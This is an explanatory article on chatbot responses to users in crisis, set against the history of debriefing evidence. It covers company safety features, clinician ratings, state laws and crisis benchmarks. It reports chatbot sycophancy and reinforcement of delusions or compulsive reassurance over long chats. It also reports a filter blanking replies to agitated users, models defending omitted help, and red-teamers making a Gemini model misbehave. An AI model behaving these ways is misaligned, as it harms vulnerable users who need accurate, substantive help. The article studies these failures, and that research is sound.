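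The results are less clear in the first hours after a trauma. *Psychological care in acute and emergency medicine* (2026) reports that one session of EMDR in an emergency department reduced later concussion-like symptoms in patients at high risk of them (P = 0.001). The reduction in PTSD narrowly missed statistical significance (P = 0.057). Figueroa and colleagues mention a trial in which three one-hour sessions of revisiting the trauma did better than assessment alone, but a later study did not reproduce the result.

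O'Neill and colleagues propose designing new single sessions for trauma survivors, matched to the stage of recovery. In the first two weeks, a session would focus on safety, anxiety and practical problems, much as PFA does. Work on the trauma itself would wait until one to three months after the event, when persistent symptoms show who needs it. Attendance would be voluntary, and people would choose how much to disclose. This plan avoids several faults critics found in debriefing.

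However, O'Neill and colleagues make an argument much like one that supporters of CISD could have made: because trauma-focused CBT works over many sessions, a condensed version might work in one. O'Neill and colleagues also write that help after trauma works best when it is "simple, brief, immediate, and practical", citing a 2021 article by Jeffrey Mitchell. They acknowledge that there is little evidence yet on single sessions for preventing or treating trauma-related disorders, and they call for large randomized trials and for evaluations that look for harm.

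## What do chatbots do when a user is in crisis, and who decided that they should?

The best-known estimates of how many people bring a crisis to a chatbot come from *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), by OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. The company estimated that in a given week, about 0.15 percent of users have a conversation with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. About 0.07 percent show possible signs of psychosis (losing touch with what is real) or mania (an abnormally elated or driven state), and 0.15 percent show signs of unusually strong emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Some users belong to more than one group.

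These rates are low, but they apply to a very large number of users. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) calculates that 0.15 percent of 900 million weekly users is 1.35 million people. By September 2026, more than a billion people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026). At the same rates, at least 1.5 million of them would show signs of suicidal planning or intent, and at least 700,000 would show signs of psychosis or mania. But the rates are more than a year old, and OpenAI warned that they might change materially with its methods and its users' behaviour.

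Rare events are also hard to count. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1.5 million of a billion users express suicidal intent in a week, and that a detector finds 90 percent of them and wrongly flags one in 1,000 of everyone else. It would correctly flag 1.35 million people, miss 150,000 and wrongly flag about a million, so more than four in ten flagged users would not be suicidal. A false alarm does little harm if the chatbot shows a helpline number, but more if the company contacts the user's mother.

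### What a steadying reply contains

OpenAI published a sample reply to a frightened user who believes aircraft are targeting them and stealing their thoughts. The reply includes most of the stabilization behaviour a chatbot can fit into one message.

The reply acknowledges that the user is scared and under stress. It says plainly that no aircraft can steal or insert thoughts, and adds that people can feel targeted when they are anxious or overwhelmed. It then offers a grounding exercise in which the user names five things they can see, four they can touch and three sounds they can hear, breathes in for four seconds and out for six, and puts their feet firmly on the floor. After more reassurance, the reply suggests talking to a professional, a trusted friend or a doctor, and gives the number for the US crisis line, 988. It ends by inviting the user to keep talking and asking "what part of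 this feels the most frightening to you right now?"

Much of this resembles psychological first aid, and the reassurance that the user isn't "crazy" has a counterpart in debriefing too. The closing question is closer to the fourth phase of CISD, when participants discussed the worst part of the event. But the question is about a present fear, not a past event, so the evidence on retelling a trauma applies only loosely. It also gives the user a reason to keep talking to ChatGPT just after ChatGPT has suggested three kinds of people to talk to. That might keep the user safe until help arrives, or it might delay their call for help, and it's impossible to tell which from the wording of the reply.

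According to the sample reply, the grounding exercise helps the brain "shift from fear mode back into the present", but OpenAI's post cites no study of the exercise. Even if the exercise calms people who are panicking, someone who believes their thoughts are being stolen may need something else.

The response includes the plain denial about the aircraft because OpenAI wants ChatGPT to avoid affirming beliefs that have no basis in reality and may be linked to distress. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, has a similar aim. It thinks its newer models do better in long conversations partly because they acknowledge a user's beliefs without reinforcing them. Not reinforcing such beliefs is difficult because chatbots tend towards sycophancy, or telling people what they want to hear.

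Anthropic tested how well its models could recover from sycophancy by having them continue old conversations in which an earlier model might have been too agreeable. Not all of these conversations were about mental health. Claude Haiku 4.5 corrected course 37 percent of the time and Claude Opus 4.5 only 10 percent. Anthropic had trained Haiku to push back more, found that this could feel excessive to users, and reduced the tendency in Opus. It describes the result as a trade-off between warmth and sycophancy. Opus did very well on Anthropic's other sycophancy test, so the 10 percent doesn't show that it is sycophantic in general. But a developer that softens a model because users dislike pushback may remove some of the pushback a deluded user needs, and it would not see this in user satisfaction scores.

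### What the app adds

Other behaviours depend on software around the model. The table lists the main ones and those in the sample reply, with the evidence that OpenAI and Anthropic offered when they described them.

| Behaviour | What it is meant to do | Evidence offered |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting risk | Notice a crisis, including one that emerges gradually | Better replies in difficult test conversations |
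| Acknowledging feelings | Show care and keep the person talking | Ratings of replies |
| Grounding and breathing | Reduce panic | None for the exercise itself |
| De-escalating delusional talk | Avoid strengthening a false belief | Ratings of replies |
| Crisis-line banner | Put the person in touch with a trained human | Studies of crisis counselling, not of banners |
| Routing to another model | Have a safer model answer | No separate result |
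| Break reminders | Interrupt very long sessions | No separate result |
| Alerts to a parent or friend | Bring in someone who knows the person | Research on social connection |

On Claude.ai, a classifier (a small AI model) scans active conversations for possible suicidal thoughts. It also looks for fiction about suicide or self-harm, since a story may be about its writer. OpenAI has added "safety summaries", which let ChatGPT take earlier conversations into account. Without them, a person who mentions a plan on Monday and asks an innocent-looking question on Thursday might seem to be in no danger. OpenAI asked psychiatrists and psychologists when the system should create a summary, how much of the past was relevant and how long the model should keep using it.

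When Anthropic's classifier flags a conversation, a banner offers a chat with a trained professional, a helpline to call or resources for the user's country. ThroughLine, which maintains a directory of helplines in more than 170 countries, supplies the listings. Anthropic also offers a safety plan on its help page, where it answers the question of whether helplines make a difference by saying that "Studies consistently show that crisis counseling reduces distress".

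That claim concerns people who reach a counsellor. For the banner to help, the user has to notice it, decide to use it and get through, and the counselling then has to work. Anthropic's posts do not report how many people who see the banner contact anyone. NPR describes how Sophie Rottenberg, 29, confided in ChatGPT for months without telling her therapist, parents or best friend how bad things were. She died by suicide in February 2025. ChatGPT had recommended 988 to her, but it is unclear whether she ever contacted the line. Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide prevention centre at Johns Hopkins, told NPR that people who intend to die need to be connected to a human trained to assess the risk and get them into care.

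The banner may be the most distinctive thing the apps add. Transluce, an independent group that tests AI systems, used simulated users in crisis to compare the consumer apps with the bare models available to developers. It found in August 2026 that, apart from the banners, the apps were not generally safer. Because the users were simulated, the test couldn't measure whether a banner leads people to call.

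Some companies have chosen to keep young users away from these conversations. Meta said in August 2025 that it would train its chatbots not to discuss suicide or self-harm with teenagers and to direct them to expert resources. Character.AI, whose users talk to invented characters, ended open-ended chats for people under 18 that November. Either policy could prevent a bad exchange or leave a teenager with nobody to confide in, and a company can restrict a conversation more easily than it can find out what the teenager does next.

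### Alerting a parent or a friend

OpenAI has gone furthest in involving another person. Since September 2025, parents who link their account to a teenager's can receive an alert when the teenager shows signs of acute distress. OpenAI extended the idea to adults in May 2026 (*Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT*, 2026).

An adult user first names another adult as a contact in the settings, and that person has a week to accept. If the software detects talk of self-harm that suggests serious danger, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways to start a conversation with that person. Trained reviewers then look at the case, and OpenAI aims to have them finish within an hour. If they agree that the danger may be serious, the contact receives a short message saying that self-harm came up in a concerning way and encouraging them to check in with the user. The message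 includes no details or transcript of the chat.

This is a careful design. The user chooses the contact, learns of a possible alert before it goes out and keeps some privacy, and the human review should catch many false alarms. But the evidence for it is indirect. OpenAI relies on guidance that social connection is one of the most important protective factors against suicide, and quotes the head of the American Psychological Association in support. People with close friends may be at lower risk for many reasons, so this guidance doesn't show that an automated message to a friend lowers the risk. The case for psychological first aid rested on similar reasoning from indirect evidence. OpenAI's announcement contains no figures on what happened to users whose contacts received an alert.

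The feature can also only help people who set it up in advance. Chatterjee (2026) reported in *NPR looked for ChatGPT's new crisis feature. It's hard to find* that someone in crisis might struggle with the setup. The psychologist Vaile Wright told NPR that many people turn to chatbots because they feel they would burden others. Those people seem the least likely to nominate a friend. Some users might say less to ChatGPT once they know an alert is possible, though others may be relieved that someone will find out.

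Human review is another possible weak point. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that could not keep up with the disturbing content in millions of ChatGPT messages. That group may not review trusted contact alerts, but meeting the one-hour target depends on having enough reviewers.

### Clinicians, policies and ratings

Deaths and lawsuits gave the companies a reason to move quickly. Families have sued several of them, claiming that chatbots led their relatives to suicide or supported them in it. By February 2026, a court had combined a number of mental health cases about ChatGPT into one California proceeding, and the plaintiffs' lawyers planned to file more, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026). At the start of September 2025, THE Journal's *OpenAI to Enhance ChatGPT Safety Features*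 (2025) reported that OpenAI was planning parental controls, one-click access to emergency services and training to ground users in reality. OpenAI introduced the parental controls that same month, too soon after the report to fit in a trial with even a one-month follow-up.

OpenAI chose its models' behaviours with the help of clinicians. For its October 2025 update, it drew experts from a network of nearly 300 physicians and psychologists who have practised in 60 countries. Some wrote ideal replies to difficult messages, while others analysed or rated the models' replies or advised on the overall approach. OpenAI used their work to write detailed guides, which it calls taxonomies, to good and bad replies in each kind of sensitive conversation. It then trained the model to follow the guides and measured how often the model did so. The Model Spec, OpenAI's general rulebook for its models,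 sets broader aims, such as respecting users' real-world relationships and paying attention to indirect signs of suicide risk.

Anthropic shapes how Claude responds to users in crisis through written instructions that Claude receives before each conversation and through reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good answers. Anthropic says it defines "appropriate" answers using people's feedback on how Claude should act and data based on its own thinking about Claude's ideal character. In-house experts advise on sensitive conversations. Anthropic also passes advice from ThroughLine to the team that trains Claude, partly so that the model gives a nuanced answer instead of refusing to talk. The International Association for Suicide Prevention is gathering further guidance from clinicians, researchers and people who have had suicidal thoughts.

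Asking clinicians to judge replies is a sensible way to choose them when there is little direct evidence. A clinician doesn't need a trial to see that a chatbot should not agree that aircraft are stealing someone's thoughts. But the clinicians are judging text. In a consulting room they can watch a patient's face, ask another question and arrange to meet again, and over the years some patients come back and show them what worked. Nobody reported telling the clinicians who rated ChatGPT's replies how the users fared. Their agreement is evidence of what experienced people expect to help.

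They did not always agree, either. Two clinicians reached the same verdict on whether a reply was desirable 71 to 77 percent of the time, which OpenAI calls fair. Some of this agreement would occur by chance. Statisticians correct for that with Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. If the clinicians called half of all replies undesirable, $p_e$ would be 0.5 and kappa would be between 0.42 and 0.54, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. OpenAI did not publish the actual split, and a more uneven one would lower kappa. So clinicians would often not all endorse any single reply, and a developer training a model on their advice has to decide whose judgement to follow.

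### What OpenAI reported, and what replaced it

OpenAI's October 2025 post contains three kinds of figures, which makes its results easy to misquote. Automated graders produced the compliance scores of 91 to 97 percent. Clinicians instead compared the new GPT-5 with the older GPT-4o and found smaller improvements. OpenAI also estimated the change in real conversations.

| Type of conversation | Compliance, automated grading (earlier GPT-5 → new) | Undesired replies, rated by clinicians (new GPT-5 vs GPT-4o) | Non-compliant replies in real use |
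|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar | 27% → 92% | 39% fewer | 65% fewer |
| Suicide and self-harm | 77% → 91% | 52% fewer | 65% fewer |
| Emotional reliance | 50% → 97% | 42% fewer | About 80% fewer |

The clinicians reviewed more than 1,800 replies, so their ratings are the more persuasive evidence that the replies improved. Undesired replies to people with signs of psychosis or mania fell by 39 percent, which means about six in ten remained. OpenAI had picked hard conversations, so the failure rate in ordinary use would be much lower.

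The jump from 27 to 92 percent probably overstates the improvement. OpenAI built the tests around cases in which its existing models were not yet giving ideal replies. A model's replies vary between attempts, so some of those failures would have disappeared if the old model had tried again. This is regression to the mean again, and it makes the starting score look worse, though it can hardly account for most of the 65-point gain.

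OpenAI has since changed its tests. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports conversations in which a simulated user responds to each of the model's replies, so problems can build up over a long exchange. Graders check every reply, not only the last. GPT-6 Astra did better than its predecessor on mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm. The score is the share of replies that comply with OpenAI's policies, so a conversation with 39 good replies and one terrible one would score 97.5 percent.

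Later that month OpenAI released MentalHealthBench, an open set of test conversations developed with more than 80 licensed mental health experts. Most earlier tests focused on emergencies, but this one also covers everyday stress and difficult relationships. Like the October 2025 figures, the Astra scores are process measures. OpenAI lists "user research" among its tools for finding risks, which could include asking users later how they were, but its published results on these behaviours describe the chatbot's replies, not how users fared afterwards.

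### What the law requires

Lawmakers have started to require some of these behaviours. By October 2026, three states had laws on how a chatbot must respond to a crisis, according to *what ai chatbots get wrong in a crisis* (Moen, 2026), an overview on the website of the app veisund.

California's SB 243, which took effect in January 2026, covers companion chatbots, meaning those that can meet a user's social needs. A company may not operate one unless it maintains a protocol for preventing content about suicidal ideation, suicide or self-harm. The company must publish this protocol, which has to include a notice referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service, such as a hotline or text line. If the company knows a user is a minor, it must also remind them at least every three hours that they should take a break and that the chatbot is not human.

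New York's law on AI companions took effect in November 2025. It requires operators to make reasonable efforts to detect and address suicidal ideation or self-harm, and to show users a notice that refers them to crisis services. Operators must also regularly remind users that they are not talking to a human.

Neither law requires evidence that the notice helps. SB 243 requires evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation, but a company could comply by using a well-validated method to recognize that a user is suicidal and then showing a notice that nobody follows. From July 2027, companies must also report to the state each year how many referral notices they have issued. This count is a process measure, so it would not show whether anyone got help. It could rise because more users are in danger, because detection has improved or because the software has become oversensitive.

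Anthropic uses similar language in its published safety procedures. When a user or a third party reports a concern about someone, its staff use "evidence-based methods" to judge how specific and imminent the risk of suicide is. Here too, "evidence-based" refers to assessing the person, not to the response.

There is still a good case for requiring a referral. It is easy to provide, users can ignore it, and waiting for trials would leave people without a phone number in the meantime. Employers could have defended debriefing in much the same way, although a useless or harmful session was far worse than an ignored banner. The greater danger is probably that the legal minimum becomes the standard response, because a company that shows the notice has complied with the law and has less reason to find out whether something else would work better.

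The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could ask for stronger evidence, but only about software that its maker intends to diagnose or treat an illness. The agency regulates such software as a medical device and can require evidence of safety and benefit. In November 2025 its Digital Health Advisory Committee discussed generative AI devices for mental health, including how they would detect suicidality, but the committee only advises the agency, so the meeting created no duties for developers. NPR notes that companies do not market general chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude as healthcare technology, and nobody regulates them as such. Anthropic's safety procedures state that Claude "is not intended to diagnose or treat" medical conditions. A company would therefore probably have to show that its chatbot worked if it promised to treat suicidal users, but not if the chatbot steadied them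 without that promise.

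## What do tests of chatbot crisis replies measure?

Makers of general chatbots don't have to show that a steadying reply helps, so most of the public evidence about these replies comes from benchmarks. A benchmark is a set of test cases that researchers run through many models and score the same way. Older benchmarks on suicide and self-harm mostly sent a model one dangerous request and checked whether it refused. Refusal is the right answer to some requests, but a person who writes that they can't see the point of going on hasn't asked for anything a chatbot should refuse, and a flat refusal might discourage them from asking anyone else for help.

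*DistressBench*, by Rein, Oathout and colleagues (2026), instead scores the help a reply offers. The researchers work at Scale AI, which supplies data and tests to AI developers. Their benchmark is worth examining in detail because they also published their checks on the scoring, including one that failed.

### How DistressBench scores a reply

The benchmark has 718 conversations in English, covering 23 kinds of crisis, from grief and loneliness to psychosis and suicide planning. Licensed clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote the user's messages. The user sends one message in 299 of the conversations and three in nearly all the others. These messages are fixed in advance, so the user's second message is the same however the chatbot replies to the first.

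Each conversation has its own checklist of 6 to 20 criteria, for a total of 6,901. A Gemini model drafted most of the checklists from clinicians' notes. The clinicians then reworded 88.5 percent of the drafted criteria and added 1,731 of their own. Each criterion is a yes-or-no question about the reply. It belongs to one of seven dimensions, such as compassion or de-escalation, and has a weight from 1 to 20 for its importance in that conversation.

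Three AI models (Claude Opus 4.8, Llama 4 Maverick and Gemini 3.1 Pro) act as judges. They read the whole conversation but score only the last reply, and the majority decides whether it meets each criterion. The score is the share of the total weight that the reply earns:

$$S = \frac{\sum_i w_i\,\ell_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

Here $w_i$ is the weight of criterion $i$, and $\ell_i$ is 1 if at least two judges say the reply meets it and 0 otherwise. A model answers every conversation three times, and its overall score is the average.

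In an invented example, a user writes that they are tired of everything and can't see the point anymore. The chatbot replies that this sounds exhausting, asks whether they are thinking of ending their life, and says that if so they can call or text 988 at any hour.

| Criterion | Dimension | Weight | Met? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognizes possible suicidal thoughts | Identification | 16 | Yes |
| Is warm without agreeing that things are hopeless | Compassionate engagement | 12 | Yes |
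| Offers a step to reduce distress now | De-escalation | 14 | No |
| Gives the 988 line | Actionable resources | 18 | Yes |
| Encourages telling a trusted person today | Actionable resources | 10 | No |
| States that it is not a clinician | Disclaimers | 4 | No |
| Does not lecture | Moralization | 6 | Yes |
| Suggests nothing dangerous | Harmless response | 20 | Yes |

The weights add up to 100 and the reply earns 72, so it scores 0.72. It loses the other 28 points for things it left out. Some counsellors might think it a good reply because it is short, asks the important question and gives a number.

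### What the models left out

That invented score is close to the real median of 71.4 percent across 25 models. The best model (Meta's Muse Spark 1.2) scored 88.4 percent and the worst 41.2 percent. The clinicians' reference replies scored 98.7 percent, but the clinicians wrote them with the checklist in front of them. Their score therefore shows that a reply can meet the criteria, but not how well a counsellor would do without seeing them. The median model met every criterion in only 2.3 percent of conversations.

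The averages hide large differences between the dimensions. The last column shows how often two clinicians gave the same verdict on a criterion.

| What the reply should do | Median model | Best model | Clinicians agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid lecturing or shaming | 98.2% | 99.2% | 85.9% |
| Avoid harmful suggestions | 94.5% | 97.0% | 84.4% |
| Show compassion | 85.2% | 96.9% | 79.7% |
| Recognize the crisis | 82.5% | 93.3% | 75.1% |
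| Point to the right help | 70.3% | 86.6% | 89.5% |
| De-escalate | 46.0% | 74.6% | 80.9% |
| State that it is not a clinician | 8.3% | 84.6% | 92.8% |

(One sentence of the paper gives the median for disclaimers as 83.3 percent. This is a misprint, as the paper's abstract and tables confirm.)

Models did well at avoiding harm and much less well at doing something useful. The disclaimers result is probably the least important, though it looks the worst. The prompt for drafting the checklists asked for one criterion per dimension, so nearly every list included a disclaimer, whether or not a clinician would have thought of it. The clinicians cut the weight of disclaimers to about 5 percent of the total. The low figure for de-escalation, which in this benchmark means giving the user practical steps to reduce distress, is harder to dismiss. Those steps would include grounding exercises like the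 one in OpenAI's sample reply. More than half the time, by weight, the median model did not give the steps the clinicians wanted. The benchmark doesn't measure whether those steps would have made users calmer.

The paper's best-known figure is that in 35.3 percent of the conversations where a model met every criterion for recognizing a crisis, it missed at least one criterion for pointing the user to help. Even the leading model did so in 15.9 percent. The invented reply above would count as a miss because it gave the 988 line but did not mention a trusted person.

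Rein and colleagues read 200 of these conversations to see what was missing. In 94.5 percent, the model had suggested some human help, and in 77 percent it had named a crisis line or emergency service. In 5.5 percent, it had suggested no human help. Models therefore offered no human help in roughly 2 percent of the conversations in which they had recognized the crisis (5.5 percent of 35.3 percent). That is still a lot of people if the rate is similar in real use, but it would be wrong to report that chatbots leave a third of suicidal users without help. In about a fifth of the longer conversations in this sample, the model had suggested help earlier but not in its last reply, much as a counsellor might not repeat a phone number every few minutes.

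The benchmark did find one plainly bad behaviour, which was that Claude Fable 5 returned an empty reply in 7.5 percent of attempts, apparently because a filter blocked it. This happened in 34 percent of attempts at conversations with an escalating user and in under 1 percent of those about suicide planning, so the filter seems to have reacted to agitation more than to danger. The researchers could not tell whose filter it was, and people who use the Claude app may never encounter it. A test that counts refusals as safe would have passed all of these empty replies. The next version, Fable 5.1, had far fewer of them and a higher overall score, 71.6 percent against 69.4. But it scored lower on the conversations that both versions answered, 72.6 percent against 74.9, so the higher overall score does not show that the replies themselves improved.

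### What does a high score mean?

The scores depend on clinicians' judgement, so it matters how much clinicians agree. Three clinicians independently checked replies to 75 of the conversations, producing 2,908 judgements. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.640, and they were unanimous on three-quarters of the criteria.

Kappa can be misleadingly low when nearly all the answers are the same. Clinicians agreed on 92.8 percent of the disclaimer criteria, yet kappa was only 0.274. Replies met these criteria about 5 percent of the time, so two people answering at random at that rate would agree with probability 0.95² + 0.05², or 0.905. This leaves little room to do better than chance, so 92.8 percent agreement gives a kappa of only (0.928 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or about 0.24. Measured by percent agreement, clinicians disagreed most about recognition of the crisis. Some seem to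 have wanted the reply to name the danger, while others accepted one that acted on the danger without naming it, and the instructions did not specify which was right.

The three judge models agreed with the clinicians more closely (0.732) than the clinicians agreed with one another, partly because a majority vote evens out individual errors. Checking judge models against clinicians is necessary because *Competency of Large Language Models in Evaluating Appropriate Responses to Suicidal Ideation* found in 2025 that three models rated replies to suicidal ideation too favourably. When Rein and colleagues replaced all three judges, the ranking of the 25 models hardly changed but scores fell by 4.5 points on average, so the ranking is more trustworthy than any particular percentage.

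The same clinicians also rated 492 replies as safe, ambiguous or unsafe, and indicated whether they would send them. They barely agreed, with a kappa of about 0.03 for safety and 0.05 for sending. Lopsided ratings may explain part of this, as they did for disclaimers, but the researchers considered the ratings too unreliable to use and withdrew the analysis that depended on them. These experienced clinicians mostly agreed on whether a reply contained a particular item, but not on whether it was safe to send to a person in distress, which is closer to what a developer needs to know.

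Those ratings are also the only evidence that clinicians tend to approve of replies with high scores. Replies that a clinician would send met 66.5 percent of the criteria on average, and replies they wouldn't send met 58.2 percent. Given one of each, choosing the higher-scoring reply would identify the one a clinician would send 63 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for a coin toss. Rein and colleagues call this weak evidence. They say they do not claim any correlation with real-world harm, and that a high score is not grounds for releasing a model as a mental health product.

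Longer replies to the same conversation also tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.43), as expected when replies earn points for each checklist item they include and rarely lose points for anything else. Muse Spark 1.2 wrote a median of 747 words, compared with 320 for the typical model, and it fell from first place to seventh after a statistical adjustment for length. The adjustment may be too harsh, since a reply needs some length to include a safety plan. But 747 words is about a page and a half, and someone in a panic seems unlikely to read all of it.

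Some of the omissions may also have been right. The researchers showed 22 of the models their own reply beside one that met a criterion they had missed, and asked which was the better message to send. The models usually chose their own reply when they weren't told the criterion, even though they could nearly always pick out the reply that met it when they were. This pattern accounted for 85 percent of the scoring weight the models had lost. When the reply lacked resources, 39 percent of the models' explanations explicitly defended the omission. Models may favour their own style, so this is poor evidence that the clinicians were wrong. But it suggests that many low scores reflect a different standard for a good reply, and that the models could have written what the clinicians wanted.

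Experts have not settled that standard either. Sentio's *Are Large Language Models Clinically Safe in Mental Health Crises?* found that only two of six models, Claude and Grok 3, consistently invited users to keep talking. Its researchers thought that more conversation might support the person until help arrives, while ending it might push them towards someone who can keep them safe, and they called for research into which reduces risk. Yet Judd, Vaz and colleagues, most of them also from Sentio University, treated inviting further talk as clinical best practice. In *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk*, they found that a model did this less often as the signs of risk increased, and they counted that as a departure from best practice. A benchmark that scores this behaviour has to count it as either good or bad, and the score will look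 equally precise in both cases.

### Simulated users

A fixed script can't react to what the chatbot writes, so *VERA-MH* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2026) uses a second model to play the user. The benchmark, which comes from the mental health company Spring Health, has 100 invented users with different ages, histories and levels of suicide risk, including ten with no risk. Each has two conversations with the chatbot. A judge model then works through a flow chart of up to 35 questions, most of them yes-or-no, and rates the chatbot on five dimensions: detecting risk, confirming it with a direct question, guiding the user to human care, supporting them, and keeping to the limits of an AI. The most serious failure decides the rating for each dimension.

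Early versions of the simulated users wrote several polished paragraphs at a time and thanked the chatbot profusely. After the developers instructed them to leave if they were no longer getting anything useful, many ended the conversation in apparent frustration. Both the gratitude and the frustration came from how the simulation was set up, so neither shows whether real users would be satisfied.

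Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026), in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, checked an earlier version with ten simulated users. Six clinicians rated 90 conversations, with three clinicians rating each one. On a scale similar to kappa, the clinicians agreed with one another at 0.77, and the judge model agreed with their consensus at 0.81. DistressBench's clinicians agreed with one another less (0.640), but its three judge models matched the clinicians' majority verdict about as well (0.821). Bentley and Belli's six clinicians all worked for Spring Health and had trained together on the rating form, which may have raised their agreement. When two of them disagreed, the most common split (27.5 percent of disagreements) was between "best practice" and "high potential for harm", the two ends of the rating scale. One different answer in the flow chart can cause this.

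The four judge models the team tried also missed between 15 and 23 percent of the clinicians' ratings of high potential harm. Clinicians found the simulated users' way of writing only "somewhat realistic", and the users' openness about suicidal thoughts matched the intended level in just 36.5 percent of ratings. People who reveal little are the hardest to recognize, so a benchmark that fails to simulate them will make chatbots look better than they are.

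Belli and colleagues describe VERA-MH as a test of safety, not efficacy. The distinction is sensible, but "safe" here still means the reply follows current expert advice. VERA-MH also covers only the model's text, so crisis banners and alerts to a friend do not count.

According to Rein and colleagues, a Harvard Business School working paper by Bentley, Van Ark and others (number 26-084) applied VERA-MH to ten general-purpose models. The models did best at detecting risk, and none scored above 30 out of 100 for guiding users to human care. Rein and colleagues regard this as the best evidence that the gap between recognizing a crisis and acting on it is real and not a product of their own test. The gap probably is real, in the sense that models leave out things clinicians want, but its size is much less certain. On DistressBench, the median model earned 70 percent for pointing users to help,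 which is very similar to the skill on which no model passed 30 on VERA-MH. The tests used different models and conversations, but they also scored replies differently, since DistressBench gives partial credit and VERA-MH bases its score on the worst failure. VERA-MH also marks down replies that list resources in an overwhelming way, so a long answer that gains points on DistressBench could lose them on VERA-MH.

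It is unknown how well either test represents real conversations. Stamatis and Hull (2026) make this criticism of simulated tests in general, and they audited more than 20,000 real conversations with their own company's mental health chatbot. Real transcripts avoid this problem, but a company is not a neutral judge of its own product, and transcripts don't show what happens after users close the app.

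### Judging the whole conversation

Some harm may build up over many replies, none of which looks bad on its own. In *Nature Medicine*, Veith Weilnhammer, Matthew Nour and colleagues describe a test for this called SIM-VAIL. According to the University of Oxford, they ran 810 conversations with nine models. Each simulated user had one of five vulnerabilities, such as depression, mania or obsessive-compulsive disorder, and wanted something from the chatbot that might make that vulnerability worse, such as agreement with a false belief. The researchers scored every exchange, not only the last.

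Concerning replies were widespread, though less so in newer models. Risk often grew gradually, as replies that seemed supportive reinforced the user's problem. For example, a person with obsessive-compulsive disorder may ask repeatedly whether they have hurt someone, feel better after each reassurance, and need the next one sooner. Every reply in such a conversation could score well for compassion. Replacing one concerning reply early on made the later exchanges safer. This finding is useful to developers, but a model played the user, so it does not show how a real person would respond. The simulated users were deliberately difficult, and the results do not indicate how often such conversations happen in ordinary use.

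Morrin (2026), in *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, argues that all tests in this area should record when a worrying sign first appears, whether it grows and how long the chatbot keeps up its safety measures. Reported cases of delusion and suicidal crisis have developed over days or weeks and sometimes thousands of messages, but most tests last a few turns and grade the end of the conversation. Morrin compares such testing to an alcohol programme that helps only people who already have jaundice, and argues that researchers should also check short tests against much longer conversations.

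DistressBench offers some support for this. Models scored 68.5 percent on conversations with several user messages and 74.2 percent on single messages, though the longer ones may just have been harder. In a separate set of 20 conversations, each about 40 exchanges long, people trying to make a Gemini model misbehave succeeded in 18. But the clinicians failed to agree on whether single replies were safe, which suggests that turn-by-turn grading can be close to worthless. The University of Oxford reports substantial agreement between SIM-VAIL's automated ratings and clinicians, perhaps because SIM-VAIL's ratings cover particular risks instead of safety in general.

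Morrin's more basic objection, which applies to long tests as well as short ones, is that two people can write much the same words in very different states of mind. The patients at highest risk are sometimes those who say the least. Morrin therefore wants researchers to measure outcomes, which requires real users. Researchers would ask people after a conversation how certain and agitated they feel and how strongly they want to continue, and then find out how they slept and whether they contacted anyone.

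### How a debriefer would have scored

DistressBench, VERA-MH and SIM-VAIL all produce process measures. They are good at catching replies that almost everyone would consider bad, such as not responding to an agitated user or agreeing with a delusion. A high score is harder to interpret because it shows that a reply contains what experts recommend, so its value depends on whether the experts are right.

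If CISD trainers had used the formula above to write a benchmark for crisis helpers in 1990, they would have taken the criteria from their manual: the helper explains confidentiality, asks each person for the facts, asks about the worst part, tells people that their reactions are normal, teaches ways of coping, and says where to find more help. The counsellor who met the fire crew would have scored close to 100 percent. Trained raters would have agreed on most items, since it is easy to hear whether someone asked a question. The Red Cross volunteer who sat with the neighbour on the kerb would have scored badly, mainly because he did not ask her what she had seen. An organization that trained its staff to raise their scores would have taught them to ask people what they had seen.

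Yet following the manual does not seem to have helped people recover, judging by the taped sessions with US peacekeepers and by Stileman and Jones's comparison of debriefings that followed it closely with looser ones.

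## Are people better off after a chatbot conversation that felt helpful?

Adults with depression or anxiety who use a mental health chatbot for several weeks tend to be better off afterward than similar people who don't, though part of their improvement would have happened anyway. Nobody knows whether the same is true for people in crisis. The largest trial did not measure suicidal thoughts, other trials excluded the people most likely to have them, and the one study that followed suicidal users for a month had no comparison group.

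### Trials with depressed and anxious users

The largest trial had the most encouraging results. In *The Well-Being Effects of Digital Mental Health Care*, Angelucci, Fábregas and Vazquez (2026) recruited 1,964 Mexican women with at least mild distress through Facebook and Instagram advertisements. Half got free access to Mindsurf, an app that combines a chatbot trained in cognitive behavioural techniques with guided exercises and a mood diary. The other half waited six months for it. Over those six months, the women with the app had better mental health than those waiting, by 0.29 standard deviations, a small to medium effect. Severe depression was about a quarter less common among them.

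This trial avoids most of the faults of the early debriefing studies. It had a comparison group, 82 percent of the women answered the last survey, and the researchers declared no financial interest in the app. To check whether participants were giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted, the researchers told a random subset what they expected to find, and the effects did not grow. But the women knew whether they had the app. The trial also tested the app as a whole, so the chatbot's own contribution is unknown. Depression was measured with the PHQ-8, which leaves out the standard nine-question version's question about suicidal thoughts. The trial therefore included severely distressed women but did not measure whether they became more or less suicidal.

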